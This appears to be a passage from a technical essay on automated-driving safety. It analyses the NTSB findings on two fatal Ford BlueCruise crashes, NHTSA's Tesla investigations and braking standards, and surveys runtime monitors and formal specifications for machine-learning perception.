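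| 0.2 s | 6 m | Stationary vehicle 8 m ahead | 0 | 72 mph |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis, whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. The unit stored details only of the one vehicle it identified as directly ahead at any given time. The Elantra could therefore have been on the object list without appearing in this record, so the first two readings do not prove that the perception system had failed to detect it.

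The next six readings were "no vehicle," which meant that the system had detected nothing relevant within 150 m. But the Elantra was in the Ford's lane and less than 51 m away, so the system missed it for at least a second.

The camera saved a picture one second before impact, in which NTSB's investigators could make out a car about 30 m ahead and what looked like a person standing beside it. The camera software reported no threat at any point in the two seconds. The picture shows that light from the Elantra was reaching the camera and that the information was lost in processing. It does not show that a detector should have found the car in time, because the investigators knew where to look. The Ford could not have braked for the person, because its pedestrian detection worked only up to 50 mph.

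A stationary vehicle first appeared in the output 0.4 s before impact, and NTSB thinks the radar most likely detected it. The confidence score was still 0, and AEB did not act. The timing suggests that the crash resulted from late detection rather than the strict confidence threshold. Full braking from the moment the vehicle appeared would have reduced the impact speed by only about 5 mph, and forward collision warning, which had no confidence threshold, did not request an alert until the last 0.2 s. The score of 0 is also hard to interpret by itself, since the Genesis had the same score while the system was tracking it.

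Two seconds of data is not enough to determine how a better monitor would have performed. At this speed, the RSS distance for a stationary car was 107 m in the earlier example, and the Ford passed that point about 3.4 s before impact. The road's shape allowed a view of the Elantra for about five seconds, though the Genesis may have blocked it for part of that time. Nobody knows whether the Elantra was on the object list at 107 m, dropped off it later, or was added only at the end.

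In San Antonio, the same type of unit saved no data. Ford suggested that the crash may have cut the power before the unit could store any. Other units in the car recorded that AEB was on and had not requested braking, but the individual sensor readings, confidence scores and camera images were lost. The sensors may have missed the Honda completely, which would call for better detection, or they may have detected it and the software scored it too low, which would call for a different threshold. The loss matters all the more because this crash was the simpler test of the sensors. The road was straight, and NTSB ruled out the possibility that another car had hidden the Honda until the last moment.

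### Why software discounts stationary radar returns

Radar's accurate closing speeds make moving vehicles easy to pick out. Suppose a car is travelling at 32 m/s behind another that is doing 25 m/s. The car in front returns an echo with a closing speed of 7 m/s, unlike anything fixed to the ground. A stopped car has no such signature. For any fixed object at an angle $\theta$ from the direction of travel, the closing speed is

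$$v_{\text{closing}} = v\cos\theta$$

where $v$ is the speed of the car carrying the radar. A stopped car straight ahead closes at 32 m/s. A sign on a gantry over the road, 2 degrees above the line of travel, closes at 31.98 m/s. Bridges, barriers and metal plates in the road surface return similar values.

The radar then has to separate these objects by direction, which it does badly. The underside of a bridge 5 m above the radar is more than 9 degrees above the horizontal at 30 m, but only 1.9 degrees above it at 150 m. Conventional car radars measure height poorly or not at all, so a distant bridge can look much like a car parked in the lane beneath it.

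Waiting until the object is closer works only at low speed. A car that brakes gently at 3 m/s² needs about 30 m to stop from 30 mph and 140 m from 65 mph. To slow comfortably for a stopped car on a motorway, ACC has to start braking at the range where the radar is most likely to be wrong.

Stopped cars in a motorway lane are also rare compared with fixed objects near it. Suppose a car passes 10,000 bridges, signs and barriers for every stopped car it meets, and its software mistakes one in 1,000 of those objects for a stopped vehicle. It would then brake by mistake ten times for each real stopped car. Braking suddenly at motorway speed when the lane ahead is clear can cause a crash with the vehicle behind.

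Ford gave essentially this reason for the ACC cut-off. It told NTSB that longer range, and therefore higher speed, brings "a greater probability of an incorrect target selection". It said its algorithms balance the risk of false detections against unnecessary braking, and that it believed the rest of the industry did something similar.

A camera can help by recognising the object as a car. The NTSB notes that manufacturers may delay or withhold automatic emergency braking when only the radar detects a stationary vehicle. Requiring the camera to confirm the radar detection prevents many false interventions, but automatic braking may fail to activate if the camera misses the vehicle.

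This arrangement is weaker at night. Radar works as well in the dark as in daylight, but the software does not rely on it to identify stationary objects. It relies on the camera, which performs worse at night. A stopped car after dark is therefore a hard case for both sensors, and the pair gives less protection than two independent sensors would. If AEB brakes only when both sensors support the decision, a miss by either one is enough to prevent braking.

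### What the investigations leave open

Investigators established that ACC and AEB shared their sensors, but the published findings are less clear about how much processing they shared. The control unit in the Philadelphia car recorded the ACC status, the fused detections and the AEB requests together, which suggests considerable overlap. But the two functions could have read the same object list or run separate tracking software on the same signals. If they used separate software, the crashes would be evidence about shared sensors rather than about the fully shared perception described earlier.

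The findings also do not establish that the detectors were learned. Neural networks were common in car cameras by 2022, but conventional radar processing also discounts stationary objects, and did so long before carmakers adopted neural networks. These crashes are best read as evidence that a planner and monitor can fail together when they share sensors, whatever software interprets the data.

Above its 65 mph cut-off, Ford's ACC would have kept driving even if the system had correctly listed the Elantra as a stationary car. Better perception alone would therefore not have changed what ACC did in either crash, but it could have helped AEB, which was allowed to brake at that speed if its confidence was high enough.

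NTSB placed the main responsibility on the drivers. In San Antonio, it found the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which arose from overreliance on the automation. It listed the inability of Ford's system, including AEB, to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it cited the driver's impairment and distraction as the cause. The contributing factors there were the driver's speed and the fact that Ford let drivers use BlueCruise without its speed-limiting function. NTSB cited the missed detection only in San Antonio, even though the detection data from that crash was lost.

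Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN story carried by KVIA, a Texas television station. Nothing in the Philadelphia record contradicts this. Hazards that arise without a defect or failure fall under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262.

The NTSB recommended that Ford prevent drivers from using BlueCruise with AEB switched off. The crash cars ran BlueCruise 1.0, which allowed this. ArcaMax reports that versions from 1.4 onwards require AEB to be on. The requirement is an improvement, but it would not have changed either crash, because both drivers had left AEB on.

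NTSB addressed the shared weakness more directly in another recommendation, asking the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that include maximum speeds for driving automation, based on what the whole system can do. Under such a limit, a carmaker whose AEB cannot reliably detect stopped cars at 75 mph would not offer hands-free driving at 75 mph. The limit would partly compensate for weak perception, but it would make the product less useful. In the Philadelphia crash, NTSB concluded that AEB and the warning system would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash if the car had been traveling at the posted 45 mph. ACC's cut-off would not have applied at that speed either.

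### Cases in which emergency braking did respond

Two functions that share sensors do not always fail together. NHTSA identified 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports involving BlueCruise or Ford's similar hands-on system in Ford's records and owner complaints. Apart from the two fatal crashes, four were frontal collisions with a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object. Many of the non-crash reports alleged that ACC had failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle. In these accounts, hard braking by the driver or intervention by AEB often prevented a collision.

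AEB might respond when ACC does not, even with the same data, because it can wait until the car is much closer. At that range, the radar can separate a vehicle from a bridge, and the vehicle covers more pixels in the camera image. AEB also has different rules about which objects to ignore. Waiting leaves less road for braking, so AEB may reduce the speed of a crash without preventing it.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, EA22002, covers many more crashes. Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering and, like BlueCruise, requires the driver to supervise. The investigation began after cars using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. In June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis and reported that AEB had intervened in about half of the crashes with first-responder and road-maintenance vehicles. In those crashes, the monitor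 reacted to an obstacle that the driving function had not avoided, but too late to prevent the impact.

That figure shows that Autopilot and AEB do not always fail together, but it cannot show how often they do, because a database of crashes leaves out the collisions that AEB prevented. Suppose Autopilot fails to slow for 100 stopped vehicles while the driver is looking away. If AEB prevents 80 collisions, brakes too late in 10 cases and does nothing in 10, investigators will see 20 crashes and find that AEB intervened in half of them. They would find the same share if AEB prevented none, braked too late in 50 cases and did nothing in the other 50.

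By the time NHTSA closed the analysis it had reviewed far more material. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. The agency examined 446 of them in detail, using onboard video and vehicle data where available, and relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions for most of the remaining 510. It placed 467 in three main groups:

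- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.
- In 145, the car lost grip, usually on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while cruise control stayed on.

Most of the others were unrelated to Autopilot, the fault of another vehicle, impossible to classify, or involved Tesla's more advanced "FSD Beta" software.

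Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA could determine how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of the 211 crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten. Drivers braked late or not at all in 82% of the 135 crashes with usable data on their response.

NHTSA concluded from these results that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla issued a recall on that basis in December 2023. The analysis did not separate failures of detection from failures of planning, or report what each sensor had detected. It shows that both the automation and the driver failed to avoid many visible obstacles, but not how many of those obstacles were missing from the object list. A separate NHTSA investigation concerns Tesla's driving software in poor visibility.

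A driving function and an emergency brake can also come from different companies. For example, comma.ai sells a device that owners add to existing cars to steer them and, in some models, control their speed. The device has its own cameras, so the carmaker's AEB could act as a partly independent monitor if it stays on. The company's software leaves the factory AEB active in many cars, but an experimental speed-control option disables it in some. Before the fatal 2018 crash, Uber had also disabled the factory AEB in its test cars while its own software was driving.

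### Test speeds and the new US braking standard

The Mach-E had performed well in the main automatic emergency braking (AEB) tests, all of which include a stationary car in the lane ahead. But the tests' top speeds were far below the speeds in the two crashes.

| Test or rule | Speed when approaching a stationary vehicle |
|---|---|
| US government ratings when Ford built the cars | Up to 25 mph for AEB, 45 mph for the warning |
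| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, at that time | Up to 25 mph |
| The same institute's protocol of April 2025 | Up to 43 mph |
| Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, at that time | Up to 50 mph |
| FMVSS 127, the new US standard | Avoid the collision up to 62 mph; apply the brakes up to 90 mph |

Good results at these speeds are weak evidence of performance at 72 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about eight times as much road to stop from 72 mph as from 25 mph, and its sensors have to identify the obstacle from farther away. In 2024, Euro NCAP began testing ACC by itself against stationary vehicles at up to 130 km/h (81 mph), too late for the 2022 Mach-E.

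No US rule set minimum performance for AEB in cars until NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024. According to NTSB, the standard requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at any speed up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90.1 mph, AEB must still activate, but the standard does not specify how much it must slow the car. The requirements also apply at night with dipped headlights. The car must avoid hitting pedestrians at speeds up to 45.4 mph.

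NTSB calculated that, to meet the 62 mph requirement, a car must start braking at least 146 feet (45 m) before the obstacle, assuming 1 g braking and 0.2 s for the brakes to build up force. At about that distance from the Elantra, 1.4 s before impact, the fused output in the Philadelphia car still contained no vehicle. To meet the standard, a system like Ford's would need to detect a stopped car more than three times as far away as this one did, with enough confidence to trigger braking immediately.

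Such a system would also help at higher speeds. NTSB calculates that if AEB in the San Antonio crash had started braking at the same 146 feet, the impact speed would have been about 39 mph instead of 74 mph. According to crash research it cites, the risk of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

But the standard does not guarantee that result. Above 62 mph, a carmaker could in principle comply with braking that starts just before impact. In Philadelphia, full braking from the first detection of the Elantra would have counted as activation, but the car would still have hit it at 67 mph. In practice, a car that can stop for an obstacle from 62 mph will probably also detect it early at 72 mph, unless its designers add a speed cut-off like the one in Ford's ACC.

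FMVSS 127 sets performance requirements and leaves the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. It does not require AEB to be independent of the driving function. A carmaker can meet it by improving the camera and radar that both functions share. That would reduce the number of missed objects, but both functions would still miss the remaining ones. The deadline for most new cars is 1 September 2029.

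## Monitors that judge whether perception is working

The monitors described so far take the object list as given and check the planned action. Engineers can also add a perception monitor, which checks whether perception is working by examining the object list or the sensor data behind it. It can trigger a warning, a lower speed or braking when something looks wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) divides these monitors into internal ones, which are part of the neural network, and external ones, which run beside it and read its inputs, internal values or outputs.

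| Check | Input | Test | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor degradation | Camera images or other raw signals | Is the sensor dirty, dazzled or looking into fog? | A driver warning or a lower speed |
| Unusual input | The data that the network receives, or its internal values | How far is this from the training data? | Rejection of the network's result |
| Confidence | The network's scores for its own detections | Is the score above a threshold? | Acceptance or rejection of each detection |
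| Track plausibility | The object list at successive moments | Could a real object have moved like this? | A flag on the suspect object |
| Cross-sensor comparison | One sensor's objects and another's objects or raw data | Do the two agree? | A missed object or a ghost object |

### Degraded sensors and Tesla's late warnings

A camera pointing into a low sun keeps delivering images on time, so a hardware test finds no fault. A degradation detector has to detect from the images that the camera can no longer show what is ahead.

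Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and its supervised driving software, FSD, now relies on cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a degradation detection system as part of that change and installed it by software update. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detection system either failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

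On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and that NHTSA is examining six more incidents.

Tesla's records described further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the warning came too late or not at all. The driving software and its warning system depended on the same cameras and failed together. Tesla began developing an update to the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

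As with the Autopilot investigation, a set of crashes cannot show the detector's success rate. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting, so this count may be too low.

The removal of radar is a major subject of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July. Tesla had submitted a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of camera-only detection. The agency requests the emails, test records and safety assessments behind that document, along with any tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 removal. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, and why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. No reply or outcome appears to be public yet, and Electrek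 notes that an engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months.

Several of the questions are about how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, then to alert the driver, then to disengage. Suppose recognition takes one second and the driver needs two more to respond. A car at 32 m/s travels 96 m before braking begins, and stopping at 6 m/s² takes another 85 m. In fog that hides everything beyond 60 m, even a prompt warning cannot help a driver avoid an obstacle that is already close.

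A detector that estimates how far the sensors can still see would be more useful than one that only raises an alarm, because the monitor could then cap the speed. With a response time of 0.5 s, a car can stop within 60 m if

$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{12} \le 60$$

which gives a maximum of 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. The cap works without any information about whether an obstacle is present. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the figures that such a rule would need, namely the maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

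### Inputs unlike the training data

A network can misclassify even a clean, sharp image if it was never trained on anything like it. Ferreira and colleagues describe a dog crossing the road in front of a network whose training categories do not include dogs, so every answer the network can give is wrong. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector measures how far an input is from the training data and rejects the network's result if the distance is too great.

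SMIRK, an open-source research prototype that brakes for pedestrians, was designed around such a check. In the plan described in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), a neural network searches the camera image for pedestrians, and a second component, the "safety cage", estimates how closely the image resembles the training data. If the image looks highly anomalous, SMIRK disregards the network and asks the driver to take over. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a safety case for the learned component, meaning a structured argument that it is safe enough for its purpose.

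The 2021 plan presents the cage as protection against missed pedestrians, but it can help only when the image is also strange. If the network misses an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street, nothing in the image should cause the cage to reject it. Even when the cage does reject an image, handing control to the driver is slow. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 m if the driver needs two seconds to take over.

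Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that the field has been measuring the wrong thing. A monitor's job is to catch wrong results, and unusual inputs are a poor substitute for them. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same definition. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer for input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer, an ideal monitor $m$ gives

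$$m(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(x) = \Omega(x) \\ 1 & \text{if } f(x) \ne \Omega(x) \end{cases}$$

where 1 means "reject". Resemblance to the training data does not enter into it, and the training set itself often contains inputs that the network gets wrong.

A perfect OOD detector can still miss most of a network's errors. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 images are unusual, and the network gets 40 of those wrong. It also gets 1% of the 9,900 ordinary images wrong, which adds 99 errors. A detector that flags exactly the 100 unusual images catches 40 of the 139 errors, or 29%, and 60 of its 100 alarms are for images the network got right.

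In experiments on widely used datasets, Guérin and colleagues found that very good results on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection could give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those results did not identify the best one for catching errors. They also trained better monitors after removing samples from the training data that the network got wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies runtime monitors to vision-based aircraft landing.

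The correct answer $\Omega(x)$ is unknown on the road, so even with the better definition, engineers still have to find a measurable signal that accompanies errors.

### Confidence scores

The network's own confidence is the easiest such signal to obtain. The perception system already discards low-confidence detections, so the obvious way to miss fewer objects is to discard fewer detections.

Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) measured the downside of this in *Safe Perception*. They ran PointPillars, a neural lidar detector published in 2019, on recorded drives from the Lyft dataset. They counted only the 3,046 objects on the road within 36 m ahead of the car and 8.5 m to the side.

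| Confidence threshold | Missed objects | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 |

Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 recovers 56 missed objects and adds 36 false detections, which may be worthwhile. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 109 false detections and recovers only two objects. The 18 objects still missed had no box scoring even 0.1, so a confidence check had almost nothing to work with. Most of the objects missed at 0.3 and below were partly hidden behind others, but at 0.3 the detector also missed a cyclist in plain view. In another scene, whether the detector reported a truck directly ahead depended on a change of 0.1 in the threshold.

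Newer detectors should do better on the same data, but the difficulty would remain because a network can be wrong with high confidence, and an object it misses entirely has no score.

### Tracks that have to obey physics

A plausibility check compares an object's reported motion with how real objects can move, so it needs no information about what the object looks like.

*A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) gives two simple examples of plausibility checks. One checks whether a sudden rise in the system's confidence that an object exists is justified. The other compares speed with size. An object less than 2 m long and wide is probably a pedestrian or cyclist, so it should not be moving faster than 20 m/s. This second check can give a false alarm when something hides most of a fast-moving truck, because the visible part looks like a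 small object.

Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, built a fuller version at Intel. Their monitor calculates an object's acceleration and turn rate from two successive reports, then predicts where the object should now be. It raises an alarm if either value is physically unrealistic, or if the predicted and reported positions differ by more than the measurement errors allow.

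The smallest sudden speed error that the check can find follows from its settings. The limit on acceleration or braking is 7 m/s², so in 0.1 s a real object's speed changes by at most 0.7 m/s. If each speed measurement has an error margin of 1 m/s, the margin on the difference between two of them is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4 m/s. A jump above

$$7 \times 0.1 + \sqrt{2} \times 1 \approx 2.1 \text{ m/s}$$

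is therefore implausible. In simulation, Buerkle and colleagues reliably detected sudden speed errors above about 2 m/s. A speed error that persisted had to exceed 6 m/s, since it produced no jump and the monitor could find it only from the object's failure to arrive where predicted. The check could not detect a constant position error at all. A car that perception always places 5 m too far away moves perfectly plausibly.

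If perception never detects an object, the check has no track to test. It can help when an object appears on the list and later disappears, as long as its rules treat an unexplained disappearance as implausible.

### One sensor's objects against another's data

Comparing two sensors can expose an object that is missing from the main object list, but whether it does depends on what the monitor compares. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) compare a camera's object list with a lidar's. Their monitor removes objects outside a safety zone around the car, whose size depends on speed and steering, then tries to match the rest by type, size and distance. Any unmatched object makes the result "inconsistent", which should eventually trigger a fallback action. If both lists are empty, the result is "consistent".

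They tested it on a stationary 1:8 model car in three laboratory scenes. The monitor accepted a traffic light that both sensors detected, and raised an alarm for a wooden dummy that only the lidar detected. It ignored the dummy when placed outside the zone. No scene contained an object that both sensors missed. The algorithm would have reported agreement in that case. Both channels used the same neural detector design, YOLO Nano, so they may share weaknesses.

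The 2021 Intel monitor avoids the second detector. Alongside its motion check, it divides the 100 m by 100 m area around the car into a grid of cells. It removes lidar points that belong to the ground or to structures the car can pass under, and uses the rest to estimate the probability $P(\zeta)$ that something occupies the cell at position $\zeta$. It then compares the grid with the object list. Let $c(\zeta, o)$ be 1 if listed object $o$, enlarged by a small margin, covers that position, and 0 if it does not. The conflict at the position is

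$$\kappa(\zeta) = \min_{o}\,\big(1 - c(\zeta, o)\big)\,P(\zeta)$$

If any listed object explains the lidar points, the conflict is zero. If none does, the conflict equals $P(\zeta)$, and a value above 0.8 signals a missed object. A similar test finds ghosts, which are listed objects with no occupied cell beneath them. For the stopped car on the motorway, lidar points in an apparently empty lane would trigger the alarm even though no network had recognised a car.

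Buerkle and colleagues tested this version by adding errors to a correct object list in the CARLA simulator. With 0.5 m cells, the grid check detected more than 90% of constant position errors of 0.7 m or more, including the kind the motion check cannot find. On real lidar recordings, its detection rate levelled off at around 90% because some objects were wholly or partly hidden from the lidar. Each check ran in under 20 ms on a low-power Intel Atom processor, a potential platform for safety-rated software. The tests included errors in position and speed, but not objects missing entirely from the list.

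*Safe Perception* supplied that test a year later. Its monitor adds a rule that keeps any lidar point that is clearly above the road surface, and two neural networks that help judge doubtful points. With PointPillars at a threshold of 0.5, adding the monitor cut missed objects from 90 to 4 and raised false detections from 9 to 62. All four objects still missed were heavily hidden, with a correctly detected vehicle between them and the car. The false detections came from overhanging branches, roadside plants and spray behind other vehicles.

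The experiment's 36 m zone is too short for the motorway car, which needs about 101 m to stop from 32 m/s with a 0.5 s response and braking at 6 m/s². Under the same assumptions, 36 m is enough to stop from 18 m/s (65 km/h). The test images also came from the same drives as the training images, so the learned parts of the system probably performed better than they would on new drives.

### Deciding whether a missed object matters

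A car that braked for every disagreement between its sensors would be unusable, and many missed objects are far from its path. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a network called SPARQ to judge which misses make the car's current plan unsafe.

The researchers made SPARQ's training examples from recorded traffic in Las Vegas. In most cases they deleted a real vehicle from a scene, let a planner choose trajectories without it, and then scored those trajectories with the vehicle put back. They scored by a ranked set of rules, with avoiding collisions first and staying on the road second. SPARQ learned to predict whether a trajectory would be rated safe, risky or safety-critical. If the car's plan is unsafe, the software selects an alternative that SPARQ rates more highly, such as a lane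 change.

On validation data, SPARQ identified 92% of the safety-critical plans, and 72% of the plans it labelled critical really were. The most cautious comparison method assumed the missed vehicle might make any physically possible manoeuvre. It identified 99% of the critical plans, but only 30% of its critical labels were correct, so a car using it would often stop unnecessarily. SPARQ assessed about 256 plans in 0.024 s, fast enough to run while driving.

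SPARQ relies on a separate monitor to find missed objects and estimate their position and speed while the car is moving. The experiments provided this information directly, so the 92% applies only when that monitor succeeds. If the monitor found half of all dangerous misses, the two together would handle at most 46%. Chakraborty and colleagues also leave robustness to unfamiliar places and driving habits to future work.

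### Who checks the supervisor?

SPARQ and SMIRK's safety cage are themselves learned from training data, so engineers have to show that they work in conditions the data did not cover. They were supposed to solve this same problem for perception. Another learned supervisor, added to check the first, would have the problem too.

In its Tesla investigation, NHTSA asks about two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requests the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the decision threshold, and the counts of correct and incorrect results. An engineer would need much the same evidence to assess an object detector.

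A learned supervisor can still be worth having if it succeeds on some of the inputs where perception fails. Catching half of the misses would halve the risk from them. But engineers can measure the share it catches only by testing it on perception's actual misses, which are rare in a good system, and they must repeat the measurement whenever either network changes. Littlewood and Rushby's method of multiplying probabilities cannot replace this testing, because it relies on a monitor simple enough to have a real chance of containing no faults.

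The stopped car on a clear, dry motorway is a harder test for these monitors than fog or a strange animal. The cameras are clean and the scene resembles thousands of training images, so nothing would trigger a degradation detector or an OOD detector. If perception produces no box for the car, there is no confidence score or track to check. A second object list helps only if the second detector finds the car. Of the checks described here, only the comparison with raw lidar data can raise an alarm when every network has failed to recognise the car. It checks whether the object list accounts for a physical measurement, whereas the others rely on the network's output or the general appearance of the scene.

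The regress also ends there, provided the comparison uses fixed rules that engineers can analyse. Buerkle and colleagues' 2022 monitor includes neural networks but limits their effect. When the height rule gives a lidar point a score above 0.9, the monitor keeps the point whatever the networks output. The networks can also keep doubtful points that the rule would have dropped. An error in them can therefore cause a false alarm or leave a doubtful object undetected, but it cannot delete a clear obstacle.

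That protection is weaker than the headline result suggests. With the height rule alone, the monitor missed 15 objects and produced 41 false detections. Adding the networks reduced the misses to 4, so the monitor depended on learned software to find 11 of the objects. A more sensitive setting of the rule also missed only 4 without the networks, but it produced 539 false detections. A safety argument that doesn't rely on the networks must therefore allow for either the 15 misses or the 539 false detections.

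Even the fixed rule depends on assumptions about the road and the sensor. It treats a slope of up to 5 degrees between neighbouring lidar points as road surface, a limit Buerkle and colleagues chose because it gave robust results in their evaluations. It also needs the laser pulses to hit the obstacle and return. In the Lyft data, more than 99.8% of the relevant objects had at least three lidar points on them, but that figure comes from one set of recordings and may not hold for a dark, low object on another road.

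## Whether perception has a specification a guard could check

The RSS distance rule fits on one line, and engineers can test a monitor's code against it for any combination of speeds and gaps. Perception has no equivalent rule. A program can check whether a system has listed every pedestrian only if someone first defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels or lidar points. Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers use machine learning for perception because they have no short, explicit statement of which output belongs to which input.

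The lack of a specification for perception complicates certification. Aslam and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both assume a complete set of requirements to test against. A learned pedestrian detector has a large collection of labelled images instead of those requirements.

### The case against a full specification

A complete definition of "pedestrian" over images would have to give the right answer for every image a camera could produce, so it would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector and nobody would need the neural network. Many computing problems avoid this difficulty because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Sorting a long list quickly takes a clever program, but a few lines of code can confirm that the result is in order. Pedestrian detection is different because confirming that a box contains a person takes about as much visual skill as drawing the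 box, and confirming that the detector missed no one means searching the whole image again.

Even perfect visual skill would not always reveal what is in a scene, because different scenes can produce the same picture. A life-size photograph of a person on the back of a van may look exactly like a person standing there. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, consider it impossible to characterise formally which images a camera could capture in a given situation.

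Object categories are also ambiguous. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, ran a detector on six frames from KITTI, a widely used set of recorded drives. In the first frame, it detected a cyclist and also a pedestrian whose box lay entirely inside the cyclist's, probably the rider. The requirement "list every pedestrian" does not specify whether the second detection is an error, or whether the detector must find everyone within lidar range or only people who cover a minimum number of pixels.

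These arguments rule out a definition over images, but engineers can still write a precise requirement about the world. For example, they can require that every person within 100 m of the car appear on the object list within 0.5 m of their true position. On a test track, where the engineers know where everyone is standing, software can check this. A guard on the road has no record of true positions, so it needs a requirement based only on what it can measure or compute while the car is moving.

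### Requirements based on human vision

One substitute for a definition is human eyesight. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the network's answers either. They score the size of a change as

$$\Delta_v(x, x') = 1 - \text{VIF}(x, x')$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the changed one, and VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of how much of the picture's information survives. They set the score to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. Their main requirement is then

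$$m(f, f^*, P_t) \ge m(f, f^*, P)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $f^*$ gives the correct answers, and $m$ is accuracy. $P$ is the set of original images, and $P_t$ is the set of images after changes that score no more than $t$, the point at which people start to make more mistakes. A variant compares the network's answers before and after the change, so it does not require $f^*$.

To find $t$, Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people pictures for 0.2 seconds each and asked whether each picture contained a car. People's accuracy stayed steady up to a score of 0.84 for artificial frost and 0.91 for random noise, but only up to 0.48 for random colour changes. The short exposure makes this a fairer standard than the NTSB investigators' unhurried look at the Philadelphia picture.

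ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, narrowly failed the noise requirement. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61. Passing required 95% confidence that accuracy had not fallen at all, but the data were consistent with a fall of up to $0.45 + 1.645 \times 0.61$, or about 1.5 points. The network failed because the test could not rule out harm from noise, even though it did not prove any.

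The requirement limits how much accuracy a network may lose when images are changed, but sets no minimum for its accuracy on the original images. A network that answered "no car" to every picture would be equally accurate before and after any change, so it would pass. Engineers can add a minimum, but that is ordinary testing against labelled data. The thresholds also apply only to one kind of image. On a set of much smaller, coarser pictures, the limit for frost dropped from 0.84 to 0.61.

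A guard could not apply this requirement on the road, because the check compares a frosted image with its clean original, and a car driving through frost has only the frosted image.

### Rules about the object list

A guard can always read the object list, so it can check rules about how the list behaves over time. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) is a formal language for writing such rules. It works on records such as "object 1, class car, probability 0.9, bounding box B1", an example from *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). *PerceMon* (2021) covers an extension that adds geometry, such as whether two boxes overlap. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, a further successor developed by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, can also express rules about three-dimensional scenes.

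One of their rules concerns confident detections of pedestrians. Without a further clause about overlapping boxes, it reads

$$\Box\,\forall a@x.\Big(\big(C(a)=\text{ped} \wedge P(a)>0.8\big) \Rightarrow \Box\big(\tau - x \le 1 \Rightarrow \exists b.\,(b=a \wedge C(b)=\text{ped} \wedge P(b)>0.7)\big)\Big)$$

The square means "at every moment from now on". The expression $\forall a@x$ takes each object $a$ in the current frame and stores the time as $x$, while $\tau$ is the time in later frames. $C$ is an object's class and $P$ its probability. In words, any pedestrian detected with a probability above 0.8 must stay on the list for the next second, still classed as a pedestrian with a probability above 0.7.

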